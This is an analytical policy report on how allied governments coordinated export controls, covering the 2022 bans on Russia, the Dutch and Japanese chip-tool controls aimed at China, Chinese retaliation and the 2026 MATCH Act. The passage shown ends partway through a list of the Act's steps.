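In Belgium, the Flemish regional government suspended every current export licence for Russia on the same day. It did not need agreement from other EU members because it had issued the licences itself.

The EU regulation of 25 February banned sales to Russia of all goods on the EU's dual-use list and on a new list of advanced technology. It amended a 2014 sanctions regulation that already banned dual-use exports to Russian military users, so the EU did not have to start from scratch. To soften the effect on companies, it let national authorities approve civilian deliveries due under contracts signed before 26 February if the exporter applied by the end of April.

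British ministers made their regulations at 8.11pm on 28 February and laid them before Parliament at 11pm, according to the official listing for the UK government's *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 3) Regulations 2022* (2022). The rules took effect the next day. They too built on existing sanctions, adding goods and technology for critical industries to measures that Britain had introduced in 2014, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's notice to exporters, *NTE 2022/04* (2022).

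Japan announced its plans on 25 February but needed longer to put them into law. On 15 March it designated 266 products and 26 technologies for an export ban, including chips and design programs for chip-making machines (The Japan Times, 2022). The trade ministry's *Japan’s Export and Import measures against Russia and Belarus (Overview)* gives 18 March as the date the ban took effect. By 25 March the government had also named 130 organisations that Japanese companies could not supply. Takayama calls this Japan's first attempt to target specific entities with export controls.

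South Korea had not joined the 2014 sanctions on Russia, but on the day of the 2022 invasion President Moon Jae-in said it would join this time. On 28 February his government decided to restrict goods on the international control lists, but it promised only to consider restricting chips and other items that Washington had added. The trade minister, Yeo Han-koo, met his American counterpart on 3 March. South Korea's exemption from the US export control list on Russia took effect the next day, after Washington had judged its controls "well-aligned" with international standards, according to *S.Korea exempt from US export control list on Russia* (Lee, 2022). The two governments announced the exemption jointly on 7 March.

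According to Kendler, the coalition had 34 members by 30 March: the 27 EU countries, the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein joined on 8 April, bringing the total to 38.

### How the exemption worked

The United States extended its foreign direct product rule to an entire country for the first time. Any foreign-made chip that the rule covered needed an American licence if the seller knew it was going to Russia. A second, stricter version covered goods for Russian military buyers.

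The United States then exempted any country that committed to "substantially similar" controls under its own law. The bureau listed these countries publicly and could exempt a country fully or only for some goods. Companies in an exempt country followed their own government's rules, while companies elsewhere had to ask the Commerce Department for a licence, which the department would probably refuse.

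The bureau's list of exempt countries included some that had promised similar controls but not yet introduced them, so Japan was exempt 22 days before its ban took effect. The bureau risked little by trusting these promises, because companies did not have to comply with the new foreign direct product rules until 26 March anyway. *United States Responds to the Crisis in Ukraine with Additional Sanctions* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives this date.

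The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Announces the Republic of Korea’s Partnership on Export Controls for Russia* (2022) explains why the United States gave up jurisdiction it had just claimed. American law reaches only goods that depend on American technology, and many countries have aerospace industries that don't. A partner's own law covers those goods too. Partners can also explain the rules to their own companies and enforce them with their own police and customs officers. The arrangement probably saved Washington work as well, since the bureau expected about 2,000 extra licence applications a year under the new rule for foreign-made goods.

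The partners also aligned their licence decisions. Kevin Wolf, who ran American export controls under President Obama, described the earlier standard, "national discretion", in written evidence to the British Parliament published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Under that standard, each country decided its own licences without having to coordinate with the others. In 2022 the partners agreed to deny licences for controlled items. They also adopted controls on 52 categories of goods, mainly for defence, aerospace and aviation, that only the United States had controlled before.

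The EU also recognised its allies' controls in its own regulation. It defined a "partner country" as one applying substantially equivalent controls, and allowed national authorities to license some civilian sales to Russian subsidiaries of companies from those countries.

The allies did not align all their measures. Some partners copied the American practice of listing Russian military buyers, while others relied on financial sanctions. Wolf wrote in December 2022 that the allies' controls on particular buyers still all differed.

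### The measures that took longer

The allies moved faster on some measures than on others. Most of the energy dates below come from *The evolution of Russia sanctions in 2022*, a review by the lawyers Fischer, Farmer and Karaman.

| Measure | Date in 2022 | Days after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| American export controls | In force 24 February | 0 |
| EU export controls | Adopted 25 February | 1 |
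| Removal of selected Russian banks from SWIFT | Announced 26 February | 2 |
| British export controls | In force 1 March | 5 |
| South Korea's exemption | In force 4 March | 8 |
| American ban on Russian oil, gas and coal | 8 March | 12 |
| Japanese ban on chips and other dual-use goods | In force 18 March | 22 |
| EU ban on Russian coal | 8 April | 43 |
| EU ban on Russian oil | Adopted 3 June | 99 |
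| End of the EU's general exception for crude oil | 5 December | 284 |
| Price cap on Russian crude oil | In force 5 December | 284 |

SWIFT is the messaging network that banks use for international payments. On 25 February the allies still had not agreed to exclude Russia from it, although the United States and Britain were in favour. The next day they announced that they would exclude selected Russian banks. This delay was only two days, while the longest delays, of six weeks or more, all concerned energy.

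The United States could ban Russian oil within two weeks because it bought relatively little. Boak wrote in March that Germany and Italy, which depended heavily on Russian energy, would be in a difficult position if the EU considered a ban. The ban the EU later adopted gave special terms to the member states that relied most on Russian oil and let most crude imports continue until December. The price cap on Russian oil came after more than nine months. Fischer and colleagues describe it as a result of the tension between denying Russia high oil revenues and easing the energy crisis.

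The same governments, responding to the same invasion, took one day to ban exports worth several billion dollars a year but 99 days to adopt a ban on Russian oil. Cost seems to explain much of the difference in speed, although oil also differs in that a country that stops buying it has to find another supplier.

### How far Russia's imports fell

By the end of March, American exports to Russia of goods under the new licence requirements had fallen 99% by value from a year earlier, according to Kendler. The drop mattered less than its size suggests because the United States supplied only about 5% of Russia's imports, while the coalition as a whole supplied about 50%. That spring, Denis Redonnet, the European Commission's chief trade enforcement officer, said EU exports to Russia had fallen by about 70%.

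Raimondo said that allied controls had cut Russia's high-tech imports by more than half. Biden had predicted the same result on the day he announced them, so it is hard to tell how far her figure was measured rather than repeated from his forecast. None of these numbers measures chips separately. Most of the evidence on chips from that period is about particular companies. Baikal Electronics, a Russian chip designer, lost access to the integrated circuits it needed. After TSMC left the Russian market, another Russian firm lost its supply of the Elbrus processors used in intelligence and military systems.

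Export controls and company withdrawals both reduced Russia's access to technology. Intel suspended exports to Russia and later its operations there, and Infineon of Germany stopped deliveries and technical support. More than 300 companies of all kinds had left by late March. Takayama reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google stopped offering cloud services in Russia, and he attributes this to the companies regulating themselves.

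Taiwan was not among the 38 countries, so TSMC had no exemption from the American rule. For advanced chips, a rule that covers any factory using American equipment can matter more than the number of countries in the coalition.

### How chips reached Russia through third countries

Officials were optimistic at first. On 29 March 2022 Borman said that the department had found no compliance problems in Asia, and that Russia would not find workarounds to get chips from Europe, Japan or South Korea. But Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, suggested that the lack of known violations might only mean that nobody was tracking them.

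Her doubts were reasonable. By December, components with allied companies' brands were turning up in Russian weapons. Wolf thought most had been shipped legally before the invasion, and he noted public reports that Russia's imports of microelectronics had dropped significantly. But he also explained that the rules would be hard to enforce because the chips were small and basic, and distributors in many countries without controls on Russia could resell them. Even if American law covered those sales, American officials were not there to stop them.

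The allies had coordinated their rules within days, but ten months later Wolf knew of no formal or informal structure for sharing information among their enforcement officials, beyond ad hoc contacts between pairs of countries.

On 19 May 2023 the US Treasury and Commerce departments warned banks that Russia was using intermediaries in third countries to evade the controls. The alert came with a first list of high-priority goods, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news service. The departments told banks to watch for importers that had begun buying these goods only after the allies imposed sanctions. The same day, the Commerce Department put 71 organisations in Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Russia on its Entity List.

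The allies responded with a shared list of the goods that Russia most needed for its weapons. The UK government published its *Common High Priority Items List* (2023) on 30 May 2023, about 15 months after the invasion. The United States followed in July with a version it had coordinated with Britain, the EU and Japan, which had 38 items in four tiers. The allies later added seven more product codes, and then machine tools. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024) gives the EU's version as of February 2024.

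The list identified goods by the six-digit customs codes that shippers use everywhere, whereas technical control lists describe goods in terms that mainly specialists understand. A freight company in Kazakhstan could look up a code without knowing American law. The list required no new treaty or technology, so the allies could probably have published it much sooner if they had planned for evasion as carefully as they had planned the bans.

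The rerouting continued for years. By the time the allies added machine tools, the United States had placed over 200 companies in third countries on its Entity List, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Japan was still adding foreign companies to its own list in January 2025. Of the 47 organisations outside Russia and Belarus that Japan had listed by then, 25 were in China and eight in Turkey. These counts don't measure what share of Russia's lost chip imports the rerouting replaced.

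### How well the case fits an AI acceleration warning

The timing offers some encouragement to allies considering a response to an acceleration warning, because in February 2022 governments agreed to costly measures on the strength of a warning, before the invasion that would justify them. But once Russian troops crossed the border, no ally could reasonably argue that the condition had not been met. An acceleration warning has no such moment, and Raimondo would have found it harder to persuade reluctant allies with a productivity figure than with deaths that the whole world would soon see.

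Russia was also a small market for the allies. American exports there had been minimal, particularly after Washington tightened its controls in 2014, and European losses came to several billion dollars a year, spread across many industries. Controls on China would cost a few industries far more, such as Japan's chip-tool industry. If the allies' slowness over Russian oil is a guide, governments would want longer to decide, and probably exceptions and compensation too.

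Existing law also helped in 2022. The allies already shared lists of dual-use goods from the international export control regimes, and the EU and Britain could widen Russia sanctions already in force. Part of this advantage would carry over to AI chips and chip-making tools, because the EU and several other allies already list many of them. Governments could suspend existing licences as quickly as Flanders did. However, the EU has no comparable sanctions on Chinese AI companies to amend, and there are no shared lists for cloud services or for the work that a data centre may do.

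Controls on AI chips might be easier to enforce than those on Russia in some respects. Russia's weapons makers could use cheap, common chips that thousands of distributors stock. A developer training a leading AI model needs tens of thousands of expensive processors that only a few companies sell, and it would struggle to collect them in small parcels. The large estimates of smuggling into China suggest that this would help but not stop evasion. A developer would also have fewer alternative suppliers, because most of the companies that could replace Nvidia's or TSMC's products are in the United States or allied countries, whereas about half of Russia's imports came from outside the coalition.

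The Russian case provides no evidence about pacing. The allies cut off an adversary and accepted some lost sales, but none had to limit the activity that worried it at its own leading companies.

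## Why did the Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making tools take most of a year?

The United States restricted sales of advanced chip-making tools to China on 7 October 2022. Japan's controls took effect 289 days later, on 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands' controls after 329 days, on 1 September. Neither ally had to pass a new law. They spent the first 112 days reaching a private understanding with Washington, and most of the rest choosing which tools to list, consulting companies and giving them notice. This case is closer to an acceleration warning than the Russia controls are, because the aim was to hold back China's advanced chipmaking and a few allied companies stood to lose a large market.

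### The campaign against a single machine

Washington began by trying to stop one sale. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine, its most advanced type, to a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials first looked for a legal way to block the shipment. A foreign-made product could need an American licence if American components made up more than 25% of its value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and, one source said, found that the American share was below that threshold.

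The officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch, and held at least four rounds of talks. In June 2019 the secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what could happen if China acquired the technology. ASML's licence had expired unused on 30 June, and the Dutch government did not issue another. *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, says that Washington had persuaded Rutte before the licence expired, whereas Reuters presents the July visit as the culmination of the effort. Both report that ASML did not ship the machine.

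The Dutch could block exports of EUV machines without announcing anything. The machines were already on the Wassenaar list, so ASML needed a licence for every export and the government only had to withhold it. Persuading the government to do so still took from 2018 to the middle of 2019. The list did not cover ASML's next-best machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, so the Netherlands could not block those as quietly and would need a new rule.

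### Washington acts alone

The American rules of October 2022 covered both AI chips and the tools for making them. The restrictions on tools took effect on the day they were announced, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Limits on Americans who support advanced chip production in China followed on 12 October, and the chip controls on 21 October. Companies could comment only afterwards, because the bureau issued the package as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered comments.

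The bureau said it had "briefed and consulted" close allies. According to Swanson's New York Times report *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (2023), the United States had been pressing the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls well before October. She also describes a gap in the rules, which extended American law to certain chips made abroad with American technology but not to chip-making machines made abroad. Dutch and Japanese companies could therefore have sold tools to the customers that American toolmakers had just lost.

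CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, written a few weeks after the allies reached their understanding, calls Washington's decision to impose controls before its allies did "a major diplomatic gamble" and gives two reasons for it. Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could because they expected controls, so Washington wanted to move quickly. It also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

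American controls could work for a while without Dutch and Japanese support because nearly every Chinese chip factory depends on American tools. CSIS estimates that China would probably have needed decades to replace those tools by itself, but could have done it in as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. With American competitors excluded from China, Dutch and Japanese companies would also have had a reason to develop substitutes.

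### From a private understanding to published rules

Dutch and Japanese officials met President Biden's national security adviser in Washington on 27 January 2023. Swanson's sources said both countries agreed that day to bar some shipments of their most advanced machinery to China. No government published the agreement. A White House spokesman confirmed the talks but would not say whether there was a deal, according to the Associated Press report *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023). ASML said two days later that it knew none of the details.

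On 14 February, Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that Japan had made no decision to strengthen restrictions on chip-making tools (METI, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)*, 2023). Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because the countries had yet to settle some details. If they were right, Nishimura's answer may have been accurate, since a government can agree on a direction before it takes a formal decision.

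The later steps are all documented in official texts. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, announced new controls in a letter to parliament on 8 March (Government of the Netherlands, *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2023). Nishimura announced Japan's plan on 31 March, according to METI. The ministry issued the final rule on 23 May, to take effect on 23 July (METI's summary of the amendment). Schreinemacher signed the Dutch order on 23 June and published it in the government gazette on 30 June, with effect from 1 September (Staatscourant, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders*, 2023).

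| Stage | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| From the American rules to the understanding of 27 January | 112 days | 112 days |
| From the understanding to the public announcement | 40 days | 63 days |
| From the announcement to the final published rule | 114 days | 53 days |
| From publication to entry into force | 63 days | 61 days |
| Total | 329 days | 289 days |

More than half of the Dutch delay came after the minister had publicly committed to the controls, while most of Japan's came before its announcement. Japan took longer to announce a plan, but it published a complete draft the same day, whereas the Dutch still had to write theirs.

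### What filled the time

#### Law and drafting

The law caused less delay than people expected, because a single minister's order was enough to impose the Dutch controls. ASML had said it believed the Dutch parliament would need to pass new laws. CSIS expected ministers to avoid this by using Article 4 of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, which concerns weapons of mass destruction, but they used Article 9, the public security provision.

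Japan's change was even smaller. Its export law and the cabinet order under it already covered equipment for making semiconductors, so the ministry only had to rewrite the ordinance that sets out the technical details. The rewrite raised the number of controlled categories of such equipment from 10 to 33, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023), a briefing by a Japanese law firm.

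The legal differences mattered more for the design of the controls. Both allies wanted to add the tools to the Wassenaar list eventually, but according to JD Supra, the Dutch chose a national list because Russia would probably veto the addition. Neither ally had adopted the American controls on tools of any type going to an advanced chip factory. Officials therefore had to describe each machine they wanted to stop precisely enough for companies to know whether they needed a licence, without covering the ordinary equipment that chipmakers everywhere use.

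#### Consultation and notice

Japan's ministry held hearings with companies before it announced anything. It then took comments on its draft from 31 March to 29 April and published the final rule 24 days later. In the United States, the tool controls took effect before companies had finished writing their comments. Japan's consultation took about a month of the 289 days, so even without it the controls would have arrived many months after the American ones.

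Both allies then allowed roughly two months between publication and entry into force. Caixin's *Japan Chip Export Curbs to Take Effect in July* (2023), which carries a Nikkei Asia report, describes Japan's two months as a public awareness period. The Dutch order refers to a minimum period between publication and entry into force, and Schreinemacher said companies needed time to adapt.

The Dutch timetable also slipped. In March the government promised to act "with the greatest of speed" and said it would introduce the restrictions before the summer, according to the engineering institution IET. JD Supra expected the list and the controls to arrive together in June. The list appeared that month, but the controls did not start until September because of the notice period.

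#### The wish not to name China

Neither government named China as the target or linked its controls to the American ones. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) cites a person familiar with the talks who attributed the secrecy to fear of Chinese retaliation. For similar reasons, the firm says, each country drafted its own measures instead of simply copying the American text.

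Japan's rule is neutral in that it applies to exports to every country, but it still singles out certain buyers. Companies can use general bulk licences only for 42 trusted destinations. According to *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by the Japanese export control centre CISTEC, officials took the Wassenaar members other than Russia and Japan itself, then added Taiwan and Singapore. About 160 other countries, including China, do not qualify. Exporters to China need individual licences, or a special bulk licence for a customer with whom they have an established relationship.

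This approach probably added some drafting time, since Japan had to revise its bulk licences as well as its list. China still protested. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* reports that China's ambassador to the Netherlands said in March that his country "won't just swallow this". It also reports that, after Japan's foreign minister visited Beijing, the Chinese foreign ministry published a summary of the meeting urging Japan not to "help a villain do evil". By the time Japan's controls took effect, Beijing had announced curbs on gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. A Kyodo report on Nordot described these curbs as apparent retaliation against the American restrictions, so the allies' careful wording may have spared them harsher retaliation.

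According to METI, Nishimura said on 4 April that Japan did not intend to follow the United States, that the measure was not an export ban, and that the ministry would approve any application that raised no risk of military use. That gave Japan room to interpret the understanding for itself. Because no text of the understanding was public, companies could not prepare, and outsiders could not tell whether either ally was late or had promised less than Washington wanted.

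### What each country controlled

The American list covered 11 types of tools that deposit thin films on a wafer. Japan listed 23 items across six stages of production, and the Dutch listed six kinds of equipment, along with related software and technology.

| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | No new entries for these tools | Four items, including DUV immersion machines | DUV immersion machines that align patterns very precisely, and protective covers for EUV masks with the machines that make them |
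| Deposition | 11 types | 11 items | Three types |
| Cleaning, etching, heat treatment and mask inspection | No separate entries | Eight items | None |
| Other tools for an advanced chip factory | Licence needed in China | No equivalent control | No equivalent control |
| Destinations | China | All countries | All countries outside the EU |

CISTEC calculates that one of Japan's 11 deposition items covered at least 95% of the tools on the American list, while the other ten covered tools that the American list did not. Japan's list was therefore broader, but American controls were broader overall because the United States also controlled tools by their intended use.

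For lithography, the allies had to decide which older machines were advanced enough to control. CSIS had predicted that they would draw the line at immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Both rules draw it there, using a formula for the smallest feature a machine can print. The formula multiplies the wavelength of the machine's light by 0.25 and divides the result by the numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use. Exporting a machine requires a licence if the answer is 45 nanometres or less.

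Immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. Multiplying that by 0.25 gives 48.25, which must be divided by an aperture of at least about 1.07 to bring the result down to 45. A lens working in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so the rule does not cover dry machines that use the same light.

The Dutch rule, unlike Japan's, covers a machine only if it can also align each new pattern with the one beneath it to within 1.5 nanometres. ASML said the controls applied to its NXT:2000i and later models, according to Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well*. An older ASML immersion machine could therefore leave the Netherlands without a Dutch licence, while a similarly imprecise machine from Japan's Nikon would need a Japanese one. This gap is significant because ASML is the larger supplier. The same article cites a Reuters report that Washington was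 not satisfied with the Dutch restrictions.

The Dutch and Japanese rules also differed in smaller ways, even where they controlled the same process. Both list machines that fill very narrow gaps between metal wires with insulating material. The Dutch rule applies when a gap is less than 25 nanometres wide and at least as deep as it is wide. In Nakagawa and colleagues' translation, Japan's draft required a depth of more than 50 nanometres. A machine designed only for gaps 20 nanometres wide and 30 deep would have needed a Dutch licence but not a Japanese one. A buyer probably could not do much with that difference alone, but it shows that after months of talks the allies had agreed on what to control but not on identical definitions.

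### What China could buy in the meantime

The delay gave Chinese chipmakers time to buy tools before the controls took effect. Newspapers reported the January understanding within days, and both governments announced their plans in March. From 30 June, buyers knew exactly which Dutch immersion machines would need a licence and how long they had to buy without one.

Few sales were at stake, but each was valuable. The Dutch government expected companies to submit 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year after that. At 20 a year, the 329 days between the American and Dutch controls would correspond to about 18 applications, not counting any rush to buy. One application may cover several machines, and each machine can make chips for many years.

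Japanese sales figures are consistent with heavy buying, but they do not prove it. A reporter told Nishimura in February 2023 that China took 33% of Japanese toolmakers' overseas sales in the 2021 fiscal year, and another said that March that it took around 30% of Japan's tool exports. In the first three quarters of 2024, China accounted for about half of Japan's chip-tool sales, though these measures are not strictly comparable. The increase came after Japan's controls took effect, so most of it must have been equipment that Japan did not list or that officials had approved. Some buyers may have been stockpiling before the next round of controls, while others may have been building factories for older chips, which the American policy was designed to allow.

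On the day of the Dutch announcement, ASML said it did not expect the controls to materially affect its financial outlook, based partly on how it expected the government to decide licences (ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023)). Sales may also have continued for some months after the order took effect in September. Fortune (2024) dates the start of the Dutch controls to January 2024, perhaps because the government had licensed some shipments in between.

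Machines already in China were a separate problem because they need regular maintenance. By April 2024, according to Fortune, the Biden administration was urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines they had sold to Chinese customers before the controls. The American rules had restricted such work by Americans since October 2022. The Dutch order covered specially designed parts, so the government could refuse licences for spares, but it did not stop Dutch engineers from working on the machines. Eighteen months after the American rules, the allies still had not closed this gap. Restricting maintenance is one of the few ways that tool controls can affect chip production already under way.

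### The later rounds

The Dutch moved much faster in their next round. On Friday 6 September 2024, the new trade minister, Reinette Klever, announced that more types of DUV lithography equipment would need a licence from the following day (Government of the Netherlands, *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment*, 2024). Existing licences stayed valid (Staatscourant, 2024). The two-month notice in 2023 was therefore at least partly a choice. But the 2024 round was also easier, because it amended an existing list, and ASML and Dutch customs had a year's experience of the licensing system.

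The next round gave companies more time to prepare. Klever announced on 15 January 2025 that certain measuring and inspection tools would need licences from 1 April, 76 days later. The expansion covered only a very limited number of technologies, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025). Staatscourant (2025) shows that the order now also rested on the Dutch Strategic Services Act, which may give the government a firmer basis for controlling technology that leaves the country without a physical shipment. Another revision that year replaced the equipment list again and withdrew a separate set of national controls. Licences that companies held under those controls before 15 November 2025 would continue under the EU regulation, according to Staatscourant (2025).

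National controls may have been a temporary substitute for EU ones, but the EU's updated common list did not take effect until 15 November 2025, a little over two years after the first Dutch order.

In 2022 the United States left controls on foreign-made tools to its allies, but in December 2024 it extended its foreign direct product rule to some of those tools. It exempted Japan and the Netherlands because they had their own controls, as it had exempted its partners in the Russia controls, but it did not exempt South Korea. The next month Japan proposed controls on 21 more items. It is hard to tell how much the American rule prompted this, because Japan may already have been preparing its proposal.

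### Did going first help?

There is a good case that Washington gained by acting before its allies did. It had asked the Netherlands and Japan for tighter controls before October 2022 without result, and both agreed less than four months after it acted alone. The American controls also took effect at once. If Washington had waited for its allies, Chinese companies could have kept buying American tools for months, along with Dutch and Japanese ones. Even a Chinese factory that obtained an ASML machine before the Dutch controls took effect would have struggled to make advanced chips without the American equipment it also needed.

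According to CSIS, the United States may also have helped by putting China's leading lithography company, SMEE, on its Entity List in December 2022. This made it harder for SMEE to obtain foreign components and compete with ASML and Nikon, so the allies had less reason to fear that a Chinese company would replace their toolmakers.

By acting before its allies were ready, Washington also showed Chinese buyers which foreign tools were likely to be controlled next. The controls on Russia avoided most of this problem because the allies had settled the main contents before the invasion. The tool controls began with only one of the three main supplier countries, so Japan could keep selling for another 289 days and the Netherlands for another 329.

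The evidence on trust is weaker. CSIS regards the agreement as a diplomatic success and credits the administration with taking the allies' wish for secrecy seriously, but it wrote before either ally had published a rule. Nishimura repeatedly denied that Japan was following Washington, which suggests that the American move made it politically harder to be seen to join. The Dutch said they wanted further restrictions to be multilateral, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023), a trade publication. However, neither government abandoned the agreement, and the Dutch widened their controls twice in the next two years.

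By imposing its own controls first, the United States probably got Japan and the Netherlands to agree sooner than it would have through more private pressure. This did little to speed up the work that followed. After the two governments agreed, Japan took 177 days to put its controls into force and the Netherlands took 217, and neither treated the matter as an emergency.

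## Why would an ally agree, and can the United States compel one that refuses?

An ally is most likely to agree when it shares Washington's view of the danger, when its companies would lose little, or when it would be worse off refusing than joining. If it refuses, the United States can still apply American rules to the ally's companies, most of which depend on American parts, technology or customers. That would stop many sales, but Washington would not have the help of the ally's customs officers, and it could damage cooperation on other matters. In early December 2026, the US Congress was close to adopting this method for chip-making tools in a bill called the MATCH Act.

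### What an ally's companies would lose

ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025 (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The 2025 share was about €9.5 billion of €32.7 billion in total sales. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) puts the 2025 share at 33%, perhaps because that figure covers only machines and excludes servicing.

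ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%, IO+ reports. On 2025 sales, the lost revenue would be €4.6–4.9 billion a year. ASML alone could lose about as much as all European exporters together stood to lose from the 2022 export bans on Russia.

Other companies would lose sales too. Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting, mentions two German suppliers to ASML, the optics maker Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, and Tokyo Electron of Japan earn an even larger share of their revenue in China than ASML does.

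Allies that make no chipmaking tools could also face higher costs. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. It could not expand that production without more DUV lithography machines, so prices would probably rise for manufacturers everywhere.

#### Whether controls create rivals

Toolmakers also argue that controls push China to build its own machines. The broker Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The same article warns that toolmakers use Chinese revenue to fund the research that keeps them ahead. A pseudonymous industry veteran quoted in the article says that if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, a Chinese lithography company could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

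The American controls of 2022 probably helped Chinese toolmakers win customers. But China was already subsidising them, and they kept growing even as Chinese companies' share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024.

The weight of this argument depends on the time scale. A Chinese company that can match ASML in ten years is a serious commercial threat to the Netherlands, but it would come too late to affect an acceleration expected within two. An ally that believed an acceleration warning would therefore worry less about future rivals. It would also have to believe that tool controls could take effect within those two years, and the case for that is weaker for stopping new sales than for stopping maintenance. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance,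 however, the output of Chinese factories would start to suffer within 12 to 18 months.

### How China has retaliated

China has answered Western technology controls mainly by restricting minerals that other countries find hard to replace. The table lists its main measures since 2023 and the event just before each one.

| Date announced | Chinese measure | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2023 | Licences for exports of gallium and germanium from 1 August | The Dutch published their tool controls on 30 June |
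| 20 October 2023 | Licences for some types of graphite, used in batteries, from 1 December | Washington tightened its chip controls on 17 October |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Washington widened its chip and tool controls on 2 December |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earth metals and magnets containing them | President Trump announced worldwide tariffs on 2 April |
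| 4 October 2025 | Ban on exports from China by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker | The Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions on 30 September |
| 9 October 2025 | Wider rare earth controls, including case-by-case decisions on supplies for making advanced chips | Washington extended its Entity List to majority-owned subsidiaries on 29 September |

Beijing gives national security reasons for most of its mineral controls, so the timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. Beijing has also used the controls to bargain. In November 2025, under a truce with Washington, it suspended the October rare earth controls for a year, and Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries for the same period.

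Most of these measures responded to something the United States had done, but allies suffered too. The licences of April 2025 applied to exports to every country, and some European and Japanese car factories stopped production within weeks while they waited for magnets. Staying out of American controls therefore does not protect an ally from this kind of retaliation.

Nexperia is the clearest case of China punishing an ally for a decision the ally made itself. Carmakers around the world ran short of chips within weeks of China blocking the company's shipments, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it and after China had begun to allow some shipments again. The dispute was about control of the company rather than exports, but it showed Dutch ministers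 how quickly China could hurt European industry by withholding cheap, ordinary chips.

China's language suggests it may take further action if Congress passes the MATCH Act. It called the bill "technological terrorism", according to tv3.lt's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*, a Lithuanian news report. Such statements indicate Beijing's position, but the actions in the table are a better guide to what it might do.

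### Who should pay

Sojun Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (2026) that Washington has to acknowledge and offset the uneven costs of export controls if it wants allied controls to last. No country makes all the technology that AI needs, so in Park's view the United States cannot slow China much without the allies that make memory chips and tools. Those allies have companies with deep ties to Chinese customers. In 2023 some Japanese policymakers and business leaders feared that following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt Japanese firms, even though the two governments shared strategic aims.

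The argument fits what happened in 2022 and 2023. Allies restricted exports to Russia, where they sold little, in days, but took most of a year to restrict chipmaking tools for China. But money would solve only part of the problem. A subsidy could make up for ASML's lost profits, and an ally could spend it on research to stay ahead of Chinese competitors. It would not help a German carmaker that can't get magnets. To deal with such shortages, allies would need shared mineral stocks or an agreement to supply one another.

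The United States has so far offered little of either kind. The MATCH Act as first introduced would require officials to brief Congress on incentives that might encourage allies to adopt matching controls, but it sets aside no money for those incentives.

### How the MATCH Act would compel allies

Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in the House on 2 April 2026. Senators Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch, both Republicans, and Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, both Democrats, introduced the Senate version, the *MATCH Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on 13 April.

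The original text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), sets out a process in four steps:

1. Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, American officials list the tools and Chinese factories to control. The tools are those that China and other "countries of concern" cannot yet make in large numbers and at comparable quality.
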